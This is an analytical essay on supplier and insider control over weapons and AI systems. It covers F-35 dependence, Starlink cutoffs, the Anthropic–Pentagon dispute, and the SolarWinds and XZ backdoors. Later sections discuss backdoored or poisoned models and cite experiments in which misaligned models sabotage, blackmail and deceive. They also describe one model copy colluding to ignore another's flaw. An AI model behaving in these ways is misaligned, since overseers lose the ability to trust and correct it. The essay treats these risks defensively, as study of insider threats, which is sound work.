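The F-35 is an American stealth fighter with 19 foreign partners and customers. It has a pilot, so it is only partly a machine enforcer, but its dependence on the seller is unusually well documented. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could disable its allies' jets with a hidden "kill switch". Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reports that the American office running the programme denied that one exists. Belgium and Switzerland also denied it. A spokesman for the German arms firm Hensoldt said it might be "more than just a rumor", but the only method he suggested in The Defense Post's account was blocking software updates. The denials came from the seller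 and committed customers, so they don't rule out a switch, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

Washington could ground exported F-35s without a kill switch, though more slowly. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes electronic units that are sealed for export control and that buyers must send to designated facilities for repair. Before each mission, the ALIS network, which ODIN is replacing, loads the jet with files describing enemy air defences and a route that avoids them. An American unit helps foreign buyers program and test these files, and American policy bars most of those buyers from testing them independently outside the continental United States. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that jets without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down.

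Suppose a buyer has 40 jets and ten spares of a sealed unit that fails about once a year in each jet (the figures are invented). The spares last three months. After that, every failure grounds a jet, and half the fleet is out of service about eight months later. If a war doubles the flying, both periods halve, so the seller's refusal takes effect fastest when the buyer most needs the jets. A real F-35 has many such units, though mechanics can take working ones from grounded jets.

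Israel has negotiated a way around much of this. It can fly its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested in February 2026 that other countries could manage without permission by "jailbreaking" their F-35s like iPhones. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify his claim. Even if he is right, new software would not supply spare parts or current data on the location of enemy radars.

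Tuinman also argued that the Americans depend on Europe in return. TechSpot quoted him as saying that the British make the jet's engines, but this is wrong, since the American company Pratt & Whitney makes them. A better example is the British arms company BAE Systems, which works on American programmes and earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023. When buyer and seller depend on each other, the seller harms itself by cutting the buyer off, but it can still do so. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the jet programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

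Using this power also worries other customers. Within weeks of the pause in aid to Ukraine, both Portugal and Canada said they were reconsidering their plans for new fighters. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said Germany might consider cancelling its order if Washington restricted German F-35s as it had Ukraine's F-16s, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025). But a worried customer may have to keep the F-35. Justin Bronk of RUSI estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it.

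### Satellite links and images over Ukraine

Ukrainian troops rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate and to control some drones. SpaceX decides where the service works. In September 2022, explosive sea drones that Ukraine had sent towards the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first said that Musk had ordered the coverage turned off. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that the coverage was already off and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.

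Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to its sources, Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. Troops lost contact with one another, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were using in battle. This does far more damage than declining to extend coverage, because the soldiers had no time to arrange an alternative.

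The same control later helped Ukraine. In February 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that SpaceX had limited the service to terminals on an approved list, cutting off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. Those units had no contract with SpaceX under which they could contest the decision.

A government can also cut off a service that private companies produce. In March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to a portal for satellite images that the American government had bought from private companies. Many of the images came from Maxar, which said the government had made the decision. The United States resumed its support within days, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to a proposed ceasefire. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere and get help from European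 allies. Russian troops were retaking ground in Russia's Kursk region at the time, but it is unclear what difference the images made, because the suspension was short and Ukraine lost other intelligence during the same period.

### Remote shutdown and the exploding pagers

One of the clearest wartime examples of remote shutdown involves farm machinery. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. A drone maker could install a similar lock, though there is no comparably documented case of a supplier using one on a weapon it had sold. A lock also puts the supplier's honest customers at risk, since an intruder who broke into the supplier's systems could use it too.

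Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, went further because the seller itself was a front. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared Israel was tracking its members' mobile phones. On 17 September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo. The New York Times reported that the Hungarian firm licensed to use the brand was an Israeli front, and former Israeli intelligence officers told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Gold Apollo knew nothing of the plan.

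A pager is equipment for a human enforcer and makes no decisions, but the pager operation against Hezbollah shows how little a buyer may learn by inspecting what it buys. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious, because the explosive was inside the battery. The pagers also worked normally for months, so a test of whether they received messages would have passed every one, much as ordinary performance tests pass a model with a backdoor. The weapon could be used only once, though, and it also injured bystanders.

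### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do.

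On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

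The department's case depended on what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, warned in a court declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only future versions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see what the department asked it; the limits on use existed only in the contract.

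Anthropic still influenced Claude through training, because it trained a new model to replace each old version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its requests. Nobody suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the case shows that a model's training can restrict a buyer without any contract or remote switch. The department and its contractors test each version before approving it. These tests should detect a model that often refuses military work, but they may miss a well-hidden backdoor.

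Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found nothing to suggest that the company would sabotage its models, and noted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority dismissed the lack of a kill switch because the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape. The majority also held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product, in the law's sense, with good intentions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court took seriously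 Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

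Meanwhile the department replaced Claude. An order of 6 March gave it 180 days, until 2 September, to do so. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the targeting system Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24, that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because several systems relied on it. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to make the change sound easy, but the department did finish it in about seven months, with the old model still available for most of that time. Michael said relying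 on a single model had been a mistake.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The department would have been in a weaker position if Claude had run on Anthropic's servers. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, replace it with a different version or block particular requests. A police force that rents a hosted model for its investigations could lose it in the middle of a case. The national security version of Claude fell between renting and owning, because Anthropic kept the rights to the model but had no access to the copies in use.

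Once a buyer has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back. The buyer can run the model on machines with no internet connection for as long as the hardware lasts. But the developer chose the training data and may have added a political bias or a backdoor before releasing the model.

American companies have adopted many such models from China because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. It recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models to compete with them.

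The chairs are reasonably concerned about how a Chinese developer might have shaped its models. But a company can partly inspect that risk by searching downloaded weights for backdoors. Replacing Chinese weights with a hosted American model would leave it with a risk it can't inspect. American open models would avoid this problem, if they are good enough.

The chairs also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. The Defense Department's seven months suggest that a determined buyer can move faster, but the department was replacing one supplier's models under a direct order. Thousands of companies that have each customised a model would probably take longer. These companies also depend on the developer for new versions. If the developer stopped publishing weights, their existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind, which is more like losing software updates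 than losing a satellite link.

### A restraint on the ruler or a second commander

Soldiers' reluctance to carry out illegal orders limits what a ruler can do, and a supplier that refuses certain uses might restore part of that limit. Anthropic's two limits covered surveillance of the ruler's own population and killing without a human decision, which are among the uses most likely to worry the public. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would offer less protection if, as Amodei argued, the law has not caught up with the technology.

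Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control belonged to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic or SpaceX.

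This objection is strongest when a supplier decides case by case. Musk's refusal over Crimea decided whether a particular attack could go ahead. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit, which would have given them a similar role, but Judge Lin found no evidence that the company sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A fixed limit in a contract interferes less, because commanders know about it in advance and can buy something else for the work it excludes.

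Past cases also give little reason to hope that suppliers will use their power against abuse. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian missiles, and suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images while pressing it to negotiate. In both cases it was pursuing its own foreign policy, not responding to abuses by the buyer's forces. Anthropic did try to prevent uses it thought wrong, but the department, whose policy is that its AI contracts must allow any lawful use, turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Henderson warned that the replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or be labelled a threat.

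A supplier can restrain a ruler only if he can't easily replace it, but that same supplier is also best placed to act as a second commander. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing Anthropic's two limits into law, which would bind every supplier without giving any of them a say in operations. If the ruler ignores the law, though, a supplier's refusal may be the only restraint left, and a foreign supplier is harder for him to threaten than a domestic one.

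## Engineers, contractors and the people who sign updates

A supplier's employees exercise whatever control it keeps over its machines. An outsider who can't win over the company may still win over one of its engineers or steal an engineer's password. A ruler who replaces checkpoint guards with cameras and software therefore still depends on the people who label the images, train the model, run the servers, hold the signing keys and repair the cameras.

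Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior and senior staff at AI developers. Junior engineers work directly with training data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states more likely attackers than insiders acting alone, but a state may also recruit an insider.

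### From source code to installed update

Programmers keep a program's source code, the text they write, in a shared repository that records every change. A build server compiles the code into instructions that a processor can run. Signing software then calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and uses the signing key to turn it into a signature. A drone that receives the update recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature with a public key it already holds. If they match, it installs the update.

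A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed this exact file. The file may still be unsafe, so an outsider who alters the program before the maker signs it doesn't need to steal the key.

The table shows what one person, or one stolen login, could do at each stage if the maker has no further checks.

| Stage | What one person or stolen login could do | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
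| Data and training | Add poisoned examples, or replace the stored weights with another model's | All that receive the model |
| Source code | Add a flaw that nobody else reviews | All that receive the update |
| Build server | Alter the program while the server compiles it | All that receive the update |
| Signing | Sign a false update | All that trust the key |
| Distribution | Hold back a security fix, but not forge an update | All that use that server |
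| Repair | Load software by hand | Usually one at a time |

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, attributes the attack on SolarWinds to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. The company never established how they first got in. The three explanations it considers most likely are an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords, and a message that tricked an employee, none of which requires a bribe.

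The intruders' program on the build server replaced one source file while Orion was compiling and then restored the original, according to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*. They never changed the repository, so a programmer who reviewed every line in it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out through its normal update process, as Krebs on Security (2021) describes.

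Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered versions, but SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them this way. Some customers never installed the download, others ran it on servers without internet access, and the intruders pursued only a small share of the rest. SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low figure, but CyberScoop gives a similar one for the whole campaign: nine American government agencies and roughly 100 companies. The intruders were spies and had good reason to leave most of these customers alone, since each extra break-in made them more likely to be noticed. An outsider who wanted to disable an army's drones on a single night would not have that reason to hold back.

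Attackers can also use hijacked updates to destroy data. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, which NetSec.news compares with SolarWinds, attackers altered a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to wipe customers' systems.

SolarWinds released the altered versions of Orion between March and June 2020, and nobody raised the alarm until the end of the year. That November the security firm FireEye, itself a customer, received an alert that someone had registered a second phone to get login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not done so. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), FireEye's chief executive told Congress that more than 100 staff worked on the investigation. They had followed almost every other lead before they took the Orion software apart and found the hidden code. FireEye caught the intruders because of what they did after getting in, and a less careful company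 might have assumed the employee had bought a new phone.

### XZ Utils

The attacker who compromised XZ Utils did not break in. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public emails and code. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained by email that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people to put pressure on him. By the end of 2022 Tan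 could change the code directly. In March 2023, almost 17 months after the first message, Tan built and published a release for the first time.

In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the package Tan published for download, not in the public repository. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected systems through SSH, the program administrators use to control remote computers, without logging in. The package's signature could not protect users. On the day the news became public, Liguori (2024) warned on a security mailing list that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered older packages too.

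A guest on the SE Radio podcast episode *Luis Rodriguez on the SSH backdoor attack* (2024) put the number of SSH servers open to the internet at more than 20 million. The backdoor could have reached far fewer, since several Linux versions don't connect SSH to XZ. It got only into test versions of systems such as Debian and Fedora, not the stable versions that most organisations use.

Freund (2024), a software developer, found the backdoor because SSH logins on his test system were using too much processor time and a memory-error checker kept reporting faults. He might never have looked if the backdoor had run a little faster. He told Debian about it on 28 March, 33 days after the first release that contained it.

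A change to a different Linux component also nearly wasted the attacker's work. Its developers accepted the change on 5 March to reduce the component's dependence on other software, and it would have cut the connection between XZ and SSH. An outsider who spends years gaining control of one component can't be sure the target will keep using it in the same way. But the public cases are those in which the attacker slipped up, so they may make this method look riskier than it is.

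### Technicians hired under false names

North Korea gets its own people hired. A worker abroad applies for a remote job using an American's identity. The employer posts a laptop to an accomplice's home in the United States, and the worker controls it from overseas. According to the Justice Department, one such operation reached more than 100 American companies with the stolen identities of at least 80 people and earned North Korea over $5 million; one of its organisers was sentenced to nine years in prison. In early 2024, a worker in the same scheme got into export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to an earlier Justice Department announcement. The IRS's *Arizona woman pleads guilty in fraud scheme that illegally generated $17 million* (2025) describes another operation that reached more than 300 companies. The practice has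 continued despite arrests, and in October 2026 the FBI seized nearly 190 laptops across Texas, according to DiMolfetta's *FBI disrupts North Korean 'laptop farms' used to fund weapons programs* (2026).

The same month, a 62-year-old defence contractor named John Kurrle pleaded guilty to lending out his identity and top secret clearance. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that his co-conspirators made at least 88 job applications in his name and received nine offers, with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. One offer was for a generative AI project for part of the US military. On a video call to check the new employee's documents, the company saw that he looked nothing like a man of Kurrle's age, and dismissed him before he did any military work. A co-conspirator's longest job under Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks and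 paid $4,800. Kurrle says he didn't know that North Korea was involved.

The clearance helped the impostor get an offer, but he was stopped when someone saw his face. He might have got through the call if he had used a younger accomplice's identity.

Governments have hired such workers too. Seol (2026) reports in the South Korean outlet iNews24 that an FBI official said in July 2026 that the bureau had just caught a North Korean working remotely for the federal government. The official did not name the agency or the job. Earlier, a court sentenced a Maryland man to 15 months in prison for helping a North Korean in China work on software for the Federal Aviation Administration. In October, South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case, a developer whom a private company had hired the year before (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

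In most of these cases the aim seems to have been to earn wages, and none of the accounts describes anyone tampering with a weapon's software. But a programmer on a military AI project has the access a saboteur would need, and North Korea could ask for sabotage later, just as a handler waits until he has a bigger task for a recruited officer.

Criminal groups recruit existing employees. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a market for employees' access, which is used for fraud, account takeovers and tampering with shipments. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that one gang sent people into victims' offices, a tactic the FBI has also documented. In the messages, the gang also discusses recruiting military personnel to spy on nuclear-armed submarines. Martin could not verify that the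 gang ever tried this, and the messages contain a good deal of boasting.

### How engineers differ from officers

An officer will accept a smaller bribe when his government is losing, because he may never collect his pension and may die if he stays. An engineer at a foreign supplier keeps her salary whoever wins and is in no danger, so besieging a checkpoint doesn't make her cheaper to bribe. She would also require a larger bribe, since she probably earns far more than an Afghan policeman.

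Other differences help the outsider. A deliberate flaw in a program can look like an honest mistake, so an engineer who plants one runs less risk of punishment than an officer who opens a gate. She may not know which army uses her code, and she may feel no loyalty to it. A colonel has to get his men to stand aside, but an engineer's colleagues can distribute malicious code without knowing it is there, as SolarWinds' staff did when they sent attackers' code to thousands of customers.

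A ruler also has less authority over engineers than over officers. He can transfer an officer, have him watched and put him before a court martial. The people who write a drone's software may be civilians at several companies in different countries, and some of the code may come from volunteers like Collin, who never agreed to guard an army's weapons. The people who can alter or sign an update may be few enough to vet thoroughly, but the ruler has to find out who they are, and his supplier may not know either.

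Collin's case shows that an attacker doesn't always need to offer money. He was overworked and glad of the help. Paying him to spend more time on the project, or giving him a colleague with a verified identity, might have protected it better than investigating his loyalty.

### Requiring a second person

The simplest protection is to require a second person to review and approve every code change and every release. An outsider then has to corrupt two people or get a bad change past an honest reviewer.

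Honest reviewers can miss malicious changes. In February 2024 somebody added a small typing error to XZ that switched off one of its security features. The repository lists Collin as the committer. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that he probably overlooked the error, though the attacker may have forged his name. In 2023 Collin had also accepted and reworked a change from a contributor called Hans Jansen, which looked like an ordinary speed improvement but later gave the backdoor a way to attach itself. Jansen reappeared in 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored release, and no other trace of him seems to exist.

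Jansen also shows that two names may belong to one attacker. If North Korea got two workers hired at the same firm, one could approve the other's changes. And a rule requiring two signatures doesn't restrain an executive who can suspend it.

### Splitting the signing key

A company can also split its signing key so that no single person can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The company treats the key as a number and draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, then gives each keyholder one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. By using a curve instead of a line, the company can require three or more keyholders.

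Suppose five people hold complete copies of the key, and an outsider has a 5% chance of recruiting each of them. The chance of recruiting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the company splits the key so that any three of the five must cooperate to use it, the chance of recruiting enough people falls to about 0.1%.

That figure assumes that the five are independent. If they have the same boss, or keep their shares on computers run by the same administrator, one success may give an attacker all five shares. The company also cannot safely reassemble the key on an ordinary computer each time it signs, since an intruder there could copy it. Newer methods let the holders sign jointly without ever reassembling the key. Splitting the key also means that an outsider could block an urgent repair by getting three holders to refuse to sign.

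Neither a split key nor a second approval at the signing stage would have stopped the SolarWinds attack. The keyholders would have signed the update in good faith, since it came from their own build server and seemed to work.

### Rebuilding the program and comparing

Reproducible builds address that weakness. Programmers remove everything that varies between compilations, such as the time of day, so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Anyone with the code can then compile it and compare hashes. SolarWinds now compiles its software in three separate environments with separate logins and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection.

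This protects against a corrupt build server but not against corrupt source code. Everyone who compiled Tan's package would have got the same backdoor. Comparing the package with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, but such packages normally contain several files that the repository lacks. Arch, another version of Linux, switched to building XZ straight from the repository on the day Freund told Debian about the backdoor. That keeps out a script added only to the package, but Tan had put the disguised test files in the repository itself.

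AI models are harder to check in this way. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training is not exactly repeatable, so an auditor who retrains a model on the same data gets slightly different weights and can't tell whether tampering caused the difference. A developer could instead save the model after every training step, but a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and saving it 100,000 times would take 200,000 terabytes.

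The developer can at least take a hash of the finished weights and regularly check that its servers, or an army's drones, are running that model. The check can detect a file swapped after training but not poisoned training data, because in that case the hash was taken from a model that was already poisoned.

### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

A tamper-evident log makes it hard for an insider to hide what he did. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outside party, it can't change earlier entries without that party noticing.

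Such a log records what each account did, but not who was using it or why. XZ's public repository preserved Tan's work under Tan's name for two years, but investigators learned very little from it about who Tan was. Logs also help only if someone keeps enough of them. After SolarWinds, six American agencies told GAO that they had too few records to work out what had happened on their networks, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). A log that shows who sent a false update a day later is useful to a prosecutor, but by then the drones have already installed the update.

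### AI models as insiders

AI agents now do some of this technical work, and armed forces give them access to secret systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes that the American government treat such models as it treats employees who could betray it. It defines an insider as someone with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, deliberately or not. Models on the Pentagon's classified networks have such access. But most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that check on analysts may not cover the models working alongside them.

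In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies take at least three precautions. Agencies should test each model in the setting where it will work, by trying to provoke it into misusing its access. They should monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. And they should limit what it can do, in case the tests and monitoring fail. Pistillo and colleagues also recommend a list of behaviours for which a model would lose its access, much as an official can lose a clearance.

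The memo's claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one goes too far. Most of its evidence of sabotage, blackmail and deception comes from experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way once deployed. The threat of prison, which deters many human insiders, has no obvious equivalent for a model. But an agency can put a model through the same staged temptation thousands of times, which it can't do with an analyst. These tests might still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

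The memo is about misaligned models, but its precautions would also help against an outsider, because a monitor that blocks a model from copying secret files works whether or not an outsider is behind the attempt. Two-person approval is harder to apply to models. If one copy of a model writes an update and another copy reviews it, a backdoor that makes the first insert a flaw may make the second ignore it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from different developers to check each other's work.

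Enforcing the rules could also be harder with models than with people. If an agency withdraws a model's clearance, every copy stops work on the same day, whereas withdrawing an analyst's clearance removes only one person. Officials who depend on the model will therefore be tempted to explain away a bad test result.

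## The cost of turning one enforcer or a whole fleet

An outsider who bribes guards has to pay each of them, but an attack on software costs about the same whether ten machines run it or a hundred thousand. Whether it is cheaper to turn humans or machines therefore depends on how many enforcers the outsider needs. A rough calculation shows at what number the software attack might become cheaper. Its inputs are invented, though a few real prices give some idea of whether they are reasonable.

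### Paying people one at a time

Suppose every guard will accept a bribe of *b* = $10,000. Turning *n* guards costs *nb*, with no discount for quantity.

The outsider may be exposed before he runs out of money. Any guard he approaches might report him, and one report could expose everyone involved. If each approach has the same independent chance *r* of leading to a report, the chance that the plot stays hidden after *n* approaches is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table assumes that *r* is 2%.

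| Guards approached | Total bribes | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 98% |
| 10 | $100,000 | 82% |
| 100 | $1 million | 13% |
| 1,000 | $10 million | About 2 in a billion |

If a single report ruins the plot, a bigger budget soon stops helping. An outsider who approaches 50 guards turns about 18 on average, because he has a 36% chance of turning all of them and otherwise turns none. If he approaches 100, the average falls to 13, at a cost of about $75,000 each. These figures assume that everyone he approaches takes the money. If half refuse, he needs 200 approaches to turn 100 guards, and the chance that nobody reports him drops below 2%.

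The result depends heavily on *r*. If only one approach in 500 led to a report, a plot that approached 100 guards would stay hidden 82% of the time. Reports matter only if the ruler can act on them. The Taliban had little need to hide their calls to besieged Afghan commanders, because the government could seldom send help.

### Paying once for a fleet

Now let *F* be the cost of an attack on a fleet of *N* machines that all run the same software, and let *p* be the chance that it succeeds. An attack that works gives the outsider every machine, so the expected cost per machine is

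*F*/(*pN*).

If *F* is $50 million and *p* is 0.1, compromising each machine costs $5,000 in a fleet of 100,000 but $500,000 in a fleet of 1,000. The attack costs the same per enforcer as bribery when *N* = *F*/(*pb*). With a $10,000 bribe, this break-even fleet has 50,000 machines. If a plot involves bribing 100 guards and one report would ruin it, the effective cost per guard rises to $75,000 and the break-even fleet shrinks to about 6,600 machines.

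The break-even fleet size also depends on how confident the guards are in their government. The next table uses a payment the Taliban actually made and prices from the earlier example of an Afghan policeman.

| Price of one person | Where the price comes from | Break-even fleet |
|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | Policeman who gives the government a 90% chance of surviving | About 26,000 |
| $10,000 | The bribe assumed here | 50,000 |
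| $1,000 | Policeman who gives it a 30% chance | 500,000 |
| $130 | Taliban payment to men who surrendered | About 3.8 million |

Soldiers are cheaper to bribe when they expect their side to lose, but that expectation doesn't make software cheaper to break into. An outsider would therefore usually do better to bribe people if the government is close to collapse. Attacking the machines makes most sense when the government is secure and its people are expensive to bribe.

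An average of $5,000 per machine also hides a large risk. Each attempt costs $50 million and fails nine times out of ten, so an outsider who can afford only one will probably get nothing. To rely on the average, he would need money for many attempts and a ruler who learned nothing from the failures. An outsider who needs only one gate opened will pay one guard $10,000, because he has no use for 100,000 machines, even at $5,000 each.

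The ruler also spends less per machine to secure a larger fleet. If spending $10 million on security halves *p*, the break-even fleet doubles to 100,000 machines. The same $10 million shared among 100,000 soldiers would give each $100, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to turn down a $10,000 bribe.

### What exploits and insiders have sold for

The closest thing to a market price for *F* comes from the trade in exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a software flaw to get into a device. The most valuable ones use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) warns that people often confuse advertised offers with real sales. It lists a reported $55 million Saudi payment to NSO, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software, and a $900,000 payment to the security firm Azimuth. The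 assumed $50 million is therefore a plausible price for a government to pay, but near the top of the range.

Published offers vary just as widely. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for ways into mobile phones when its competitors Zerodium and Crowdfense listed at most $2.5 million and $3 million, according to SecurityWeek. Operation Zero's chief executive said the competitors probably paid more than they advertised. Crowdfense later raised its offer for iPhone exploits to between $5 million and $7 million, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*.

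One recent sale shows the price of both software and a person. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* quotes a prosecutor as saying the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. At $4 million, that would be $2 a device or less. Lawfare reports that Williams made only $1.3 million, perhaps because the contracts also included later payments for technical support.

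If $4 million bought everything an outsider needed to attack a fleet, with the same 10% chance of success, the break-even fleet would have only 4,000 machines. But the broker bought components, which someone still had to turn into a working attack, and access to a phone is much less than control of a weapon. The sale is better evidence of what a well-placed insider costs. Williams received enough to bribe 130 to 400 guards at $10,000 each, but a buyer had to approach only one person instead of hundreds.

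AI is making some of this work much cheaper. In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm XBOW used AI agents to build an attack that could take over a Windows computer when its user opened a web page in Chrome. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that this took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, though it followed months of earlier work. The researcher said that before language models, four people would have needed six to nine months. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that a critical flaw AI models could not find in May cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack.

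If AI cut *F* from $50 million to $5 million and changed nothing else, the break-even fleet would fall to 5,000 machines. But rulers and their suppliers can use the same tools to find flaws first, which would lower *p*. XBOW reported the flaws it found to Google, which fixed them and paid the firm $250,000.

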